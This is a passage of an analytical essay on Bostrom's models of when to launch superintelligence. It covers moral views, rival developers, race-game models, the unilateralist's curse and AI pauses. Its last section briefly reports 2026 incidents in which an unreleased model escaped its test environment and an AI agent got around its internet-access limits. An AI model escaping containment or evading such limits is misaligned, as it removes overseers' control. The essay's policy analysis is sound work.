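|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | At once | 14 years |
| Plus 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| Plus life twice as good | At once | 6.7 years | At once | 27 years |
| Plus diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

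Bostrom concludes that the adjustments don't change the basic pattern of modest delays. That's true in the second column, but where progress is slow, the best delay can range from zero to several decades, depending on how much people care about the distant future. Even in the cautious version, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the launch still has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

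### Before and after the system exists

A more detailed model quantifies the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects during a pause between building the system and launching it. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more and 2% after that. If the system is available now with a risk of 5%, the best pause is 0.3 years (3.6 months). For a risk of 20% or 50% it is 1.3 years, and for 80% or more it is 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends exactly when progress slows to the next rate.

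The results are more startling if people can also choose how quickly to develop the system. Suppose it is ten years away, the present risk is 50%, and research before it exists removes 5% of the risk each year. On this model it would be best to have the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. The risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with about 16% if people took the full ten years and then paused for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the approach of developing quickly and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It only works if whoever rushes to develop the system can be counted on to pause before launching it, and he adds that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

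The best launch date also depends on the death rate. If medicine cut the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system became available, the best pause with a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 years for people who discount the future only a little. If the death rate doubled instead, the best pause with a starting risk of 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

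### Letting tests decide

In the models so far, people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom drops this assumption and supposes that the initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Developers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A pass makes the lower values more likely, and a failure makes the higher ones more likely. After each test, the developers decide whether to launch or keep working.

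If progress is again fast and then slow, and the system is available now, this policy leads to an average wait of 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1% and 8.9 years if it was really 99%, whereas a fixed launch date would give the same wait in both cases.

Tests don't always make the launch safer. In one scenario they cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and doubled the average wait from 1.5 years to three. In another they brought the launch forward by two years and raised the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results made people confident enough to launch early. The expected benefit rose in all eight scenarios, though never by more than 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the infrequent and fairly insensitive tests he assumed. Better tests could also help researchers find what to fix.

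### Who has reason to hurry

An 85-year-old with heart failure has a stronger reason to want an early launch than a healthy student, who will almost certainly survive a five-year pause when the older person may not. Bostrom points out that people who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a good one.

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom thinks this weighting makes the best launch date earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor generally gain from an earlier launch. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

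It also matters who counts as badly off. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 without a medicine, when there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. This counts against giving the young priority on the grounds that the old have already had their share of life.

A different view is that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. That would favour a much later launch, because the young could lose a full life in a catastrophe and the old would gain little from success. Bostrom suspects that people find this view attractive because old age today usually brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining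 year for excellent health, so they valued their time highly even in poor health.

Bostrom expects the effects of affection between generations to roughly cancel. Grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

### Objections to the moral view

Bostrom meant to analyse the best date on the impersonal view as well, but left that for later work, which he said he might never do. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In his PDF, he calls it "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, he calls it "plausible". "Plausible" fits the evidence better, because the conclusion depends heavily on assumed rates of safety progress.

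Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the choice of moral view settles the answer before any modelling is done. He argued that if only living people count, and only AI can make them nearly immortal, they should obviously gamble almost everything on AI. Earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for a much smaller chance of immortality, and we might not exist. He also thought that practically any politician would be horrified by universal infertility, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

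Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his all-things-considered view. He wanted to know what follows from it because it may be part of a more complicated and more plausible view. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about present citizens than about everyone who might ever live equally, since they spend far more on amenities for current voters than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave large debts to their successors.

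Both have a point, because most people probably fall between these two extremes. Another participant in the discussion cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked simply and directly. That is some evidence against Habryka's picture of ordinary opinion. But caring only moderately about humanity's survival is still far from not caring at all, which is what the models assume.

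Jan Kulveit, another commenter, made a narrower criticism that doesn't depend on counting future people. Existing people care about more than their own health and lifespan. They may want their children to have happy lives, the world to carry on, or to live in a world they understand. Someone who dies at 80 believing that humanity will continue gets something that someone who dies at 80 in an extinction doesn't. Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences, but he thought that AI might help people understand the world and that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the analysis he had postponed. This reply is weak because, on many versions of the person-affecting view, a living person's wish for humanity to survive is part of that person's interests.

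In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom's work on existential risk, makes similar but stronger complaints. He thinks the 2026 paper mostly favours rushing. In his view, the remarks about its limits let Bostrom disown conclusions readers will draw anyway, and researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. When Kulveit raised a similar worry about readers quoting the paper out of context, Bostrom agreed that it was plausible.

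Häggström is especially struck that the paper can favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk of disaster. The simplest timing model does produce that result when safety makes no progress. But with 3% discounting, the model's answer for the same case is never to launch, even after the adjustments for quality and caution. His criticism applies more to the headline figures than to the paper's more careful models.

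His objection about consent seems to me the hardest to answer.

A heart patient can choose whether to have an operation, but a developer who launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. Häggström grants that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. Bostrom replied to a related comment that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but it also means that a favourable result doesn't give anyone permission to launch.

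### Living longer without superintelligence

Several commenters complained that the main models include no route to a much longer life except superintelligence. Other research might slow ageing, and some people hope that cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death, will let future doctors revive them. If either worked, waiting would lead to fewer permanent deaths.

Bostrom's models show how much slower ageing could matter. Suppose people became confident that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90% within five years. They could then expect fewer deaths during a 50-year wait for a very safe launch than during a ten-year wait at today's death rate. But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he builds elaborate scenarios for safety progress. The omission biases his main results towards an early launch.

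He explained in the comments that he was doubtful partly because progress against ageing has been slow and treatments might be too expensive to reach most of the world quickly. He thinks cryonics may already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it. He also suggested that advanced AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he saw as another reason to place any pause late in development.

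### Trading survival for income

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a similar gamble in which the main benefit is higher consumption. He asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In his simple model, as summarised by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), a planner chooses how many years to use AI. More years of use bring faster growth in consumption but also a higher chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by people's wellbeing from consumption.

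According to The Digital Speaker's short summary of the work, *AI: The Double-Edged Sword of Progress*, growth of 10% a year would raise incomes about 50-fold in 40 years. In exchange, people might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, which adds up to a one-in-three chance of extinction over the same period.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. The model is simple enough to rework for different values. Assume that a year of life is worth six times what a person now consumes in a year, which reproduces the one-in-three figure when the coefficient is 1:

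| Risk aversion | What each doubling of income adds | Best period of use | Final income | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the last doubling | 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the last | 4.5 years | 1.6 times higher | 4.4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 years | 1.3 times higher | 2.4% |

These figures come from reworking the set-up, not from Jones's paper. They show why anyone hoping mainly for greater wealth should be much more cautious than Bostrom's calculations suggest. People who already live comfortably gain less from each further doubling of income, but they would lose everything in an extinction.

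The case for hurrying on behalf of living people rests mainly on medicine. Bostrom reports that in Jones's work, the total risk worth taking is much greater if AI can reduce mortality. Success would then give people more life, which is what failure would destroy, and it wouldn't matter much that a rich person has little use for more money. Under Bostrom's rule for a now-or-never choice, merely doubling average remaining life from 40 years to 80 would justify a risk of up to 50%.

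The danger in Jones's model also differs from a launch risk because it continues as long as people use the technology. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to cover pauses. In 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the original results on pausing. With the corrected code, a pause was best in some cases where it had not been before.

### Giving weight to both views

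Someone unsure whether future people count could try to average the two views. Take the example from the previous section, in which launch risk starts at 10%, falls at a rate of 0.1 a year, and background risk is 0.1% a year. With Bostrom's death rate, the person-affecting view favours launching at once, while the impersonal view favours waiting 23 years. Each plan can be scored as a percentage of the best result available on each view:

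| Wait | Person-affecting score | Impersonal score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 93% |
| 5 years | 92% | 97% |
| 10 years | 84% | 99% |
| 23 years | 63% | 100% |

If the interests of people alive today and the impersonal view get equal weight, launching at once comes out best, because living people lose a larger share of what they could have by waiting than the long-run future gains. With 80% of the weight on the impersonal view, the best wait is about seven years, and with 90% it is about 13.

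Percentages are only one way to compare the views, though. Counting lives instead puts far more at stake on the impersonal view, so giving that view even 1% of the weight makes 23 years the best wait. The method of comparison therefore matters more than how confident anyone is in either view, and neither view provides a neutral way to convert between them. A more realistic death rate removes part of the disagreement. At the present rate of 0.8%, the person-affecting view would itself favour waiting about four years in this example.

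We can avoid setting an exchange rate between present and future lives by asking how much living people would give up. A commenter on Bostrom's paper reran the first timing model on the assumption that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves them with 1,008 years and lets them wait 11 years, by which time the launch risk is about 6% rather than 19%. Many parents would surely make that trade for their grandchildren, so in this model even a modest concern for the future delays launch by about ten years.

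Bostrom suggested treating the person-affecting view as one party in a "moral parliament", where each moral view sends delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates for future people could ask for a longer wait, and in return support spending on research into ageing and better care for those likely to die before the launch. Every fall in the death rate would weaken the person-affecting case against waiting longer. Bostrom said that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

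## How does pressure from rival developers change the best launch date?

The calculations so far assume that a developer can wait without a rival launching first. Adding a rival can either reduce the best wait from decades to zero or hardly change it, depending on how much worse the rival's launch would be.

### The stopping condition with a rival

Binder's rule was to launch once the yearly percentage gain in launch value falls to the level of the background risk. The derivation below is new and extends Binder's model to include a rival developer.

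The pre-emption rate (r) is the yearly probability that a rival launches first, and B is the expected share of attainable value that the rival's launch would secure. B is on the same scale as the developer's own launch value (G), so if B is 0, the rival's launch would be as bad as extinction.

1. While the developer waits, a catastrophe may happen (h), resources shrink (d) and a rival may launch (r). The developer's own launch in year t therefore contributes e^(−(h + d + r)t) × G to the worth of the plan.
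2. A rival's launch may still secure something. In each year before t, the plan also has a chance r of ending with B.
3. Postponing the launch a little raises G at the rate G′, puts (h + d + r)G at risk and adds a chance of B worth rB. The worth of the plan changes at the rate e^(−(h + d + r)t) × (G′ − (h + d + r)G + rB).
4. Waiting pays as long as that rate is positive. Dividing by G gives the point at which to launch:

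G′/G = h + d + r(1 − B/G)

The new term is the chance that a rival goes first, r, multiplied by the share of value that would be lost if it did. The term is zero if the rival's launch would be just as good as the developer's own, however likely the rival is to win. If the rival's launch would be worthless, the term equals r and counts the same as a risk of extinction.

Take the earlier example, in which launch risk starts at 10% and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year, and background risk is 0.1% a year. The best wait with no rival was 23 years. Now suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival launches first. Ignoring lost resources, which are tiny, the developer should launch when its launch risk reaches:

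p = (h + r(1 − B)) ÷ (h + r + 0.1)

If B is 0, the risk threshold for launching is 34%. The system is already safer than that, so the developer should launch at once. If B is 0.8, the threshold is about 7%, which takes three years to reach, and if B is 0.9, it is 4%, which takes nine years. Immediate launch is best only if B is below about 0.72.

The expected share of value secured by different waits is as follows:

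| Wait | Chance that the rival goes first | B = 0 | B = 0.8 | B = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 years | 14% | 79.5% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| 9 years | 36% | 60.6% | 89.5% | 93.1% |
| 23 years | 68% | 30.6% | 84.8% | 91.6% |

A developer that launches at once because it thinks B is 0 loses only about three percentage points if B is really 0.9, while one that waits nine years because it thinks B is 0.9 loses 29 points if B is really 0. A developer that is unsure about its rival therefore has reason to launch sooner. Each plan's value rises in proportion to B, so the developer can choose its launch date using the average of the possible values of B, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 90% chance that B is 0.9 and a 10% chance that it is 0, the average is 0.81, and the best wait falls from nine years to less than four.

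The race argument therefore depends on how much worse the rival's launch would be than the developer's own. In this example, if the rival had equally good aims, rushing would make sense only if the rival's launch risk were at least 28%, compared with the developer's 10%. If the rival's system were equally safe, its aims would have to secure at least a fifth less value.

### Why developers may underestimate B

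If two developers each believe that the other's launch would be much worse for the world than their own, at least one of them is wrong. The belief is convenient for both because it lets them see winning, which they already want, as a duty.

A developer also knows its own precautions in detail but may hear about a rival's mainly when they fail. A rival that keeps its safety research secret will look more careless than it is. Some of the danger may not depend on who launches. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a careful company's system might be nearly as dangerous as a careless one's.

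A company beaten to superintelligence may go bankrupt, and a government may lose its influence, but we can't infer from either loss how much attainable value the winner's system would secure. On the person-affecting view, the difference in value between a rival's launch and one's own could be even smaller, since a cure for cancer works equally well whichever country's system discovered it.

There is a good reason to lower B, though. B should measure the value of the rival's launch only in cases where the rival launches first, and a rival may launch first because it skipped precautions. An average over everything the rival might do would then make B too high.

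### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

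A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, but if e is 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster, which is like setting B to zero even when the rival's system is perfectly safe.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when:

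s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The other cases need longer calculations, but the reasoning is similar. The table puts numbers into the formulas with μ at 2, which means that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the head start a team could get by dropping every precaution:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
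|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The percentages are the chance of disaster, which rises with the number of teams and falls when teams care more about one another's success. This suggests that merging projects or agreeing on common aims would reduce the risk. The risk also falls as μ rises, because skipping precautions then gives a team less of an advantage.

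More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. A team that knows it is only just ahead has a reason to cut precautions to stay there, while a team that knows nothing about anyone's capabilities can't tell whether cutting them would make any difference. Adding teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capabilities, because the weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win in a large field. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

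The model covers a single contest in which each team chooses its precautions once. A team can't respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too, so the model probably makes openness look worse than it would be in a race that lasts for years.

### A launcher who looks after itself

Enmity isn't the only reason decision-makers might take more risk than is best for humanity. Binder pointed out that most of them care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's. A nuclear war might destroy a government without ending humanity, so the government faces a higher background risk than humanity does.

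In the worked example without a rival, humanity's best plan was to launch when launch risk fell to 1%. A government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would launch at 9%. An elderly leader hoping for a cure for ageing might accept an even higher risk. For someone with a 2.5% yearly risk of death, the same formula gives a launch risk of 20%.

Binder concluded that publishing safety research can increase the danger, which he called a risk compensation effect. Suppose a careful developer will launch once its risk falls to 1%, while a threatened government is holding back a system with a launch risk of 12% that it has no way to improve. The careful developer then publishes a technique that cuts the government's risk to 8%, and the government launches. If the careful developer would otherwise have reached 1% and launched first, publishing has raised the danger from 1% to 8%.

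Publishing has the opposite effect if the government was going to launch anyway. In the example with a 5% pre-emption rate, making the rival safer might raise B from 0.8 to 0.9. The careful developer's best wait would then grow from three years to nine, and the expected share of value would rise from 90.6% to 93.1%. Before sharing a safety technique, a developer should therefore consider whether the recipient is delaying its launch until it has that technique.

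### The most optimistic developer launches first

Even if developers were neither selfish nor hostile to each other, a problem would remain. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom can take some action that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, the action happens more often than it should, because only one member has to overestimate its benefits.

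Suppose launching now would be a mistake, but each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of thinking it a good idea. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. If launching required a majority of the five to agree, the chance would be less than 1%.

The launch date also depends on the least worried developer, however many careful ones there are. In the worked example, a developer who thinks the system is half as dangerous as it really is will launch seven years too early, and one who thinks it is a tenth as dangerous will launch today.

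*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares that curse with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower, and a developer can similarly treat other capable developers' restraint as evidence that launching is a bad idea. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every kind of agent, because agents who know they are fallible can compensate by acting more cautiously.

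Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give weight to what the rest of the group would do. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support the principle, as its proposers concede. The objection is fair in most situations, because others can usually correct a mistake. If a lone scientist publishes an unpopular theory that turns out to be false, for example, other scientists can refute it. Nobody could correct a mistaken launch that was irreversible, so the general record of people who defied the consensus is a poor guide to that decision.

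Developers, like philosophers, will probably make similar mistakes, so it is less likely that only one of them will be wrong. But a majority vote is also less reliable, because most of them could be wrong together.

### The case for racing

Many people in American politics think losing the AI race would be intolerable. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leopold Aschenbrenner, Trammell's co-author and a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligence would give its owners complete military dominance. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work.

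Supporters of racing doubt that rivals would also hold back. After prominent researchers called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion in investment. If one country stopped alone, that might change only who launches superintelligence.

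*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example of the reasoning behind it. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the world. If American leaders regard all these outcomes as equally bad, they will build now, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance.

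This depends on treating a successful Chinese launch as no better than extinction. Suppose instead that Americans value the present situation and a successful launch of their own equally, at 1, and a Chinese launch at B. Building now is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 0.8 + 0.2B, so holding back is better if B is above 0.5.

The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view to these imagined leaders. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. One reason to agree with him is that people can eventually overthrow a tyranny. That reason would disappear if a superintelligent system enforced the tyranny forever, so a very low B is easier to defend for an irreversible launch by a monstrous regime. That argument doesn't justify giving every foreign government or competing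 company the same low B.

### How racing could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand what is at stake. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

If superintelligence could neutralise nuclear weapons, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. The project's energy use and supply chains would make it hard to hide. If the rival could steal the research, it would have less reason to attack, but the United States would lose its lead.

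A sudden advantage large enough to defeat every army would probably require very rapid progress in AI. That would leave researchers little time to learn how to control the system, and a race would tempt governments to move people from safety work to building it faster. Even if researchers could control it, the few people in charge could have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end American democracy.

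In the stopping condition, racing can raise background risk (h) by making war more likely, and it can lower the racer's own G by worsening safety and concentrating power more dangerously. Someone who argues for racing by comparing a careful American launch with a reckless Chinese one is using the wrong G, because the American launch would be the product of a race.

The argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden, total advantage. If progress is gradual, a rival has less reason for a desperate attack, and a lead brings less danger and less power. Katzke and Futerman would say this also leaves little reason to race. But a country could still want a large economic or military lead well short of world domination, and their argument applies less to that case.

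*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that rivals may misjudge each other's strength. Governments can count missiles, but measures of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. Even an unjustified fear that a rival's AI could find hidden missile submarines might make a government quicker to attack in a crisis. Other experts are less worried. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent.

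### Whether a shared danger restrains rivals

Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a **trust dilemma**, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. People often call the race a **prisoner's dilemma** instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

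With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The required chance is this low because the payoff for racing alone is low. If a lone racer got 9, the required chance would be 50%, and if it got more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The disagreement is therefore about how well a country would do by racing alone, and the dangers of racing are offered as evidence that it would do badly.

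*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that rational players may launch even when they expect a net loss. Suppose a country's rival is certain to launch next year, and any launch has a 40% chance of destroying everyone. Launching first gives the country a 60% chance of controlling the future, while waiting gives it none. The chance of destruction is 40% either way, so it doesn't affect the decision, no matter how terrible destruction would be. Tan calls the conditions that lead to such launches the "suicide region". Greater danger makes the region larger because it makes launching worse without making players less willing to launch.

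This result depends on two strong assumptions: that a rival's victory is worth almost nothing and that waiting cannot reduce the chance of disaster. Tan proposes changing the incentives by giving the loser a share of the winner's gains, which would make losing more bearable, and by imposing heavy liability, which would make an unsafe launch more expensive. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that liability could still deter a developer who can't tell in advance whether people would survive a failure.

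*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a country that pauses may still win, and that it will win safely if it does, so pausing can be the better choice. In this model, a country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Whether a country should race depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win, which is set at 1.

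Roussel and colleagues model two equally capable countries competing for a winner-takes-all prize. Under one set of assumptions, both countries race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. In one case with unequal countries, the leader pauses and the country behind it races, hoping to catch up.

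These numbers make a pause look more achievable than Tan does, but they rest on the optimistic assumption that a paused country's eventual launch carries no risk. If it carried some, pausing would prevent fewer catastrophes and a country would have less reason to do it.

### What rivals can see

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study companies that can observe one another during the race. They start from a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

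In their model, each advance raises profits but may cause a disaster that ends both companies' business. A company should stop when the percentage gain in profit from going further falls to the rate of disaster. This is much like Binder's condition, with profit in place of safety. Competition postpones that point because a company that advances alone takes customers from its rival. In one example, companies with fixed market shares stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.3, but companies competing for customers may continue until it reaches 0.8.

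If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends, because a company can stop knowing that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If the rival finds out late, the company that stops falls behind while its rival keeps racing and the danger remains. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

The outcome also depends on how much the companies trust each other. If each thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, stopping at once becomes possible. Faster news can briefly make matters worse here, because each company is tempted to wait for confirmation and let the other stop first.

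Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows companies to pause and resume while safety research catches up. In the model, companies race if the risk of disaster is low and can keep to a safe pace if it is high. At intermediate risks, either can happen. Suppose profits would grow 10% a year if both companies raced and 6% a year if both kept pace with safety research. Going slowly together is more profitable if racing brings a constant disaster risk of more than 4% a year. Either company might still gain by breaking away, especially if it can hide its progress and build up a lead before the other responds.

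Secrecy therefore does harm in these models, whereas ignorance made the race safer in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ because *Racing to the Precipice* models a single contest, where knowing exactly how far a rival trails can tempt a team to skimp on safety. In a long race, seeing that a rival has slowed down makes it safe for a team to slow down too.

### How developers raise the pressure on one another

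The stopping condition takes r as given, but developers' own actions partly determine r. If one company hurries because it fears a rival, the rival has more reason to hurry too, which seems to confirm the first company's fear. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American effort to beat China could prompt China to start racing. A leader can also raise r unintentionally, since rivals can steal or copy its advances.

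The best wait in the worked example changes with r as follows:

| Yearly chance that a rival goes first | B = 0 | B = 0.8 | B = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 1 month | 13 years | 17 years |
| 5% | At once | 3 years | 9 years |
| 20% | At once | At once | 4 years |

Suppose two developers each face a 20% chance a year that the other will launch first, and each puts B at 0.8. Both should launch immediately, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. If an agreement cut the yearly chance of being beaten to 1%, both could wait 13 years and launch at a risk below 3%. The expected share of value would rise from 90% to 94%, even allowing for the chance that one of them cheats. Neither developer could achieve this alone, because each one's r depends on what the other does.

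A promise to wait helps only if the rival is racing out of fear, since a company racing for profit may welcome the lead. Agreements also do little when each developer believes the other's launch would be worthless. In that case, even a remaining 1% yearly chance of cheating is enough to reduce the best wait to a month.

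## Can a wait be arranged, and what harm could it do?

Rivals who trusted each other might be able to wait 13 years, but no AI developer has yet held back for more than a few months. Biologists once agreed to stop dangerous work for slightly longer, under easier conditions.

### The moratorium of 1974 and the letter of 2023

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA spliced together from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. Seven months later, in February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

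Several things made this easier than pausing AI. Few laboratories could do the experiments, public grants paid for most of them, and hardly anyone's fortune depended on them yet. The request covered a short list of experiments, and the conference gave it a natural end. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow, concentrating on laboratory accidents and mostly leaving aside whether people should ever redesign human genes.

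In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched his own AI company that year.

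Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about safety research, but people can deliberate about aims without a model to study.

### The halts of 2026

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The news site Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*.

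Both leading American developers nevertheless halted some work within months. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks.

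AI company employees had called for something broader in July, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase in September and linked to the letter. He wanted developers to slow down enough to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that there be an attempt to coordinate with China. This was a marked change of tone from an earlier essay, which he had ended with the words "We have no time to lose" and which Häggström had criticised for that ending.

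*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had already raised, at a staff meeting, the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. He endorsed Amodei's call, and later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause followed several security failures, including one in which an AI agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI described the pause again on 30 November, after which Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

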